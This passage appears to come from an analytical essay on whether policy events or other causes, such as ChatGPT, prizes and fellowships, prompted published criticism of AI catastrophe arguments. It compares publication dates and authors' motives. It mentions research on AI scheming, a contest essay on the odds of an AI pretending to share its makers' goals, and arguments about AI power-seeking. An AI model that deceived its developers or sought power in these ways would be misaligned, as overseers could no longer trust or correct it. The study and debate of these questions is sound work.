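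Outsiders also argued in public. Pinker debated the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in July 2022, and New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) quotes their exchange. Pinker objected to treating intelligence as "an undefined superpower" instead of a set of mechanisms with limits. Aaronson replied that we would seem to have superpowers to someone from a few centuries ago, since we can summon billions of people onto a handheld screen. Pinker's letter of September 2026 repeats the objection about mechanisms. Alexander's challenge gave him an occasion to make this argument, but he had already made it in 2022.

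Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collected many more objections in *AI Risk Skepticism*, mostly to refute them. They sorted sceptics by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". An earlier survey with the same title, by Yampolskiy (2021), ended with ways to make AI researchers less sceptical. Neither survey is neutral, but the quotations and references in the later one show how old some familiar arguments are.

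| Later version | Earlier version |
|---|---|
| LeCun, 2023: a wish to dominate doesn't follow from intelligence | A 2017 headline has LeCun, as Facebook's head of AI, saying that AI won't seek to dominate humanity |
| Schneier, 2023: lesser dangers will arrive first | Rohin Shah, 2019: AI will probably fail in smaller ways before it fails in "extinction-level ways" |
| Thorstad, 2022: the growth that an intelligence explosion needs is implausible | François Chollet, 2017: an essay called *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* |
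| Andreessen Horowitz, 2025: rules "based on speculative fear" | Robert Atkinson, 2019: rules "based on speculative fears" would slow technology down |

Only Atkinson's is a policy objection. The others concern premises, and their authors made them years before any of the events of 2023.

### Counting the critics

It is harder to establish that criticism increased, because no good count of critical publications by year seems to exist. The bibliography of Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy is a poor substitute, but it gives dates for 126 of its 139 entries.

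| Before 2014 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 40 | 18 | 14 | 8 | 12 |

The list has nothing later than 2021, so it can't show what happened after ChatGPT's release. It also mixes sceptics with people who answered them and includes Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence.

The peak in 2017 may partly reflect how the two researchers searched. Still, that year has more than three times as many entries as the average for the other years from 2014 to 2021, and SB 1047 was seven years away. Some of the titles suggest that a famous person's warning can provoke replies without any bill. One, from WIRED, begins "Elon Musk is wrong". But there was some political argument in 2017 too. In June, IBM told Congress that the "real disaster" would be to abandon or inhibit the technology before it reached its full potential.

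*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) has a better time series, for Swedish media. Coders sorted articles about AI by the kind of risk they discussed. The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, a month after ChatGPT appeared and two months before the pause letter. Articles about short-term risks increased most, while those about long-term risks rose more modestly. This is decent evidence that ChatGPT drew attention to AI before any of the open letters did, at least in Sweden. But the coders counted all articles about risk, so the series doesn't measure how many replied to the catastrophe argument.

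A similar count of replies would have to be monthly. ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement all appeared between 30 November 2022 and 30 May 2023, so a yearly count would put nearly all their effects in the same year.

### Which works came first

Dates can rule out some causes even without a count, because a bill can't have prompted a paper whose first public draft came before it. Philosophical Studies published Thorstad's paper on the intelligence explosion in 2024, the year of SB 1047, but he had circulated it in 2022. Gallow's paper also appeared in 2024, but the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2023 version.

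The same agenda cites work by Adam Bales, who examined one of the coherence arguments that Grace had listed. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap, a trader can keep taking their money indefinitely. The argument is that advanced AI will avoid such exploitation, and must therefore act as if it were maximising expected utility. Bales argues that this conclusion doesn't follow in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023).

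The table compares the earliest known date of each work with a nearby policy event.

| Work | Earliest known date | Policy event | Could the event have prompted the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Cannon on orthogonality | 2022 | Pause letter, March 2023 | No |
| Grace | August 2022 | Pause letter | No |
| Thorstad on the intelligence explosion | About November 2022 | Pause letter | No |
| Gallow on power-seeking | 2023 | SB 1047, early 2024 | No, though the 2023 letters might have |
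| Bales on exploitation | 2023 | SB 1047 | No, though the 2023 letters might have |
| Schneier's post | June 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Yes, since he was explaining why he regretted signing it |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | April 2025 | Veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | Yes, and the essay discusses the bill |
| RAND's extinction scenarios | May 2025 | Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, 2022 | Perhaps indirectly |
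| *Lessons from a Chimp* | July 2025 | Renaming of the British institute, February 2025 | Possibly, though the paper was about research methods |
| The Mechanize founders' essay | November 2025 | State laws of 2025 | Possibly, though they were answering a book |

The test is good at ruling out SB 1047 as a cause but poor at showing that anything was a cause. A "possibly" in the last column means only that the order of events allows a causal link.

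The test also depends on which policies count. The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021, before all the works in the table, so policy stakes could have motivated even the earliest of them. But the proposal mainly regulated risky uses of AI, such as in hiring, and nothing in the papers by Grace or Thorstad suggests that either writer was trying to influence it.

### What the authors say

Andreessen gave the clearest political reason for writing when he said that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. Dean Ball connected his essay to his opposition to the government's actions. *Lessons from a Chimp* says that rigour matters partly because studies of scheming could influence policy.

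Other writers give reasons that don't involve policy. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini say they wrote one post for an essay competition while they were philosophy fellows at the Center for AI Safety. D'Alessandro says *Is Deontological AI Safe?* (2023) came from the first half of the same fellowship. Swoboda and colleagues wanted to correct an imbalance between the press and academic journals. In the March 2023 passage that Marginal Revolution reproduces, Pinker was annoyed by a community that "distinguishes itself by raw brainpower" and had, in his view, gone from preventing malaria to imagining supercomputers full of uploaded minds. He didn't mention a law or the pause letter there.

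These statements describe the occasion for writing better than the motive. Someone who enters a competition may also be worried about a bill, and a company with money at stake has good reason to talk about principles rather than money. Andreessen's explanation is more credible than most because presenting a philosophical essay as an answer to Washington was hardly flattering.

### Money from people worried about AI

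Grants and prizes explain more of the writing about the premises of AI risk arguments than any bill does, and the people who offered them mostly feared AI. According to the EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize*, the Future Fund, a charity linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, issued a call on 23 September 2022 for work that would inform its assumptions about AI. The fund put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 15% if AGI arrived by 2070. It offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%.

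That competition collapsed, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, took up the idea. *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft 2022) appeared on 21 November, nine days before ChatGPT's release. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro 2023) opened the contest to entries on 10 March, twelve days before the pause letter. Neither ChatGPT's release nor the pause letter can explain why the contest existed, although both may have increased the number of entries before it closed on 31 May.

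*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winners from 135 entries. One of the two top prizes of $50,000 went to an essay arguing that financial markets aren't pricing in AGI within 30 years, which bears on P1. The other went to Quintin Pope, who argued that evolution is no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI's abilities after which it no longer behaves well. His essay challenges one use of the comparison with evolution that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on for P2. David Wheaton won a smaller prize for arguing that the chance of an AI pretending to share its makers' goals is below 1% by default.

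Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, in which skilled forecasters had estimated AI risk to be low. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the foundation's view of AI. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out.

The prizes probably created less new work than these sums suggest. Open Philanthropy divided $225,000 among the six winners. That averages about $1,700 per entry, which wouldn't pay for many weeks of a philosopher's time. The foundation also hoped to bring out work that people had already begun for the Future Fund. But the prizes gave critics with half-finished essays a reason to finish them and an interested, well-informed audience.

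The Center for AI Safety paid for philosophy more directly. It reports in *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* that its fellows, including Gallow, produced eighteen papers and a special issue of Philosophical Studies. Not all eighteen papers were rebuttals. Some, for example, were about interpretability, the study of how AI systems work inside. D'Alessandro posted his draft on 27 May 2023, three days before the Center issued the extinction statement.

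Such funding could make critics timid, since a philosopher who hopes for another grant has a reason to be polite to the funder. It doesn't seem to have softened Gallow's conclusions. Schukraft also says that judges sometimes rewarded an essay for arguing clearly for a conclusion the judges rejected. A more plausible problem is that funding influences which subjects get studied. A funder that wants to know whether AI will be misaligned will probably get more papers on P2 than on, say, whether its own money distorts the field.

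### ChatGPT, books and incidents

The release of ChatGPT is the strongest rival explanation for the general increase, but policy may also have contributed. The release made people worry about AI, some of those people persuaded Wiener to write a bill, and trade associations wrote letters opposing the bill. ChatGPT and the bill were therefore both causes of the letters, though neither was necessary for Thorstad to write his 2022 draft.

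Researchers could separate the effect of policy stakes from the effect of chatbots by comparing places that had the same chatbots but different bills. If critical articles increased in California during the summer of 2024 and stayed level in states with no comparable bill, SB 1047 would be the more likely cause. A similar increase everywhere would suggest a national event, such as the release of a new model.

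Faster progress has probably changed the content of criticism more than its amount. In the 2023 survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy describe a frequent objection that superintelligence is hundreds, if not thousands, of years away. Few critics would now seriously say that. Pinker admits that he underestimated language models, and Ball accepts much of P1. Critics who can no longer make this easy objection have to argue against P2, P3 or P4 instead, or stop objecting.

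Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book gave critics a single version of the argument to answer, which in the incentive model makes a rebuttal easier to write. The book clearly prompted the Mechanize founders' essay and Chilson's review.

The incidents of 2026 had a similar effect on journalists, who could discuss the attack on Hugging Face without reading Bostrom. The replies of September 2026 followed that attack and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Congress was also considering the FRONTIER Act, so policy may have increased the number of replies, but Prospect and the *Los Angeles Times* were answering the warnings.

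### Whether academic criticism was scarce

In January 2025, Swoboda and colleagues wrote that "hardly any scholarly publications" rigorously developed a position against the case for existential risk, naming Müller and Cannon's paper as an exception. Their reference list also includes a blog post by Thorstad about distraction, but it omits his 2024 journal article on the intelligence explosion, Gallow's 2024 article on power-seeking, Sharadin's 2024 paper, and Bales's paper.

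The claim was therefore out of date about work on individual premises, but it was more accurate about complete opposing positions. Gallow and Bales each attack one inference, and Thorstad's journal article concerns only the intelligence explosion. None of them tries to show that AI catastrophe as a whole is unlikely. In January 2025, a reader would have struggled to find a scholarly counterpart to Carlsmith's report that went through all the premises and defended a low estimate of the risk.

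Philosophers had also begun to answer one another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, discuss Gallow's objection and agree that an AI might want some power without wanting it enough to exterminate people, much as a state may seek power and still care a little about foreigners. Goldstein describes a "growing group" of academic philosophers working on AI safety. He belongs to that group and may be biased, but the special issue is evidence for his claim.

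A scarcity of rebuttals would be weak evidence for the catastrophe argument in any case. In a 2019 essay that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, Philip Trammell pointed out that people who find an opening argument unconvincing tend to stop reading, so those who reach the deeper arguments are mostly people it persuaded. Suppose that 1,000 scholars read a summary of P1 and 900 reject it. If the other 100 go on to write papers, almost everyone in the literature will accept P1, although 90% of the scholars who considered it didn't. We can't tell from the silence of the other 900 whether their reasons were good or poor.

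### The three predictions

Under the incentive model, critical texts should cluster around policy decisions. Nine of the eleven dated texts in the sample of opposition to SB 1047 are from August 2024, when legislators took their final votes. But people can only write letters against a bill once it exists, so this is weak evidence for the model. For criticism in general, the 2017 peak and the September 2026 replies suggest that prominent warnings matter at least as much as votes.

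The evidence better supports the prediction that text meant to influence a decision will lean towards policy objections. All twelve texts against SB 1047 and all nine passages from the AI Action Plan docket contain them. Selection could explain part of this, since people who dislike a law are the ones who write to oppose it. Comparing what the same author writes for different audiences avoids that problem, but Andreessen and his firm are the only clear example, and an imperfect one.

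The evidence on premise-level writing is mixed. Andreessen denied P2 in an essay aimed partly at Washington, and the Mechanize founders, who had a business to protect, attacked P2 at length though they could have written about compliance costs instead. A defender of the model could say that both wanted to impress engineers and investors, who care about the argument, but would need evidence of that from outside the essays.

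The prizes are a fairer test because the funders said in advance what they needed to know. Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to spend on AI risk, and the Future Fund had published the probability it wanted critics to change. Both funders asked for arguments about the premises and got them, as the model predicts when a decision depends on whether a premise is true. But the decisions were about how two charities should spend their money, and no legislature was involved.
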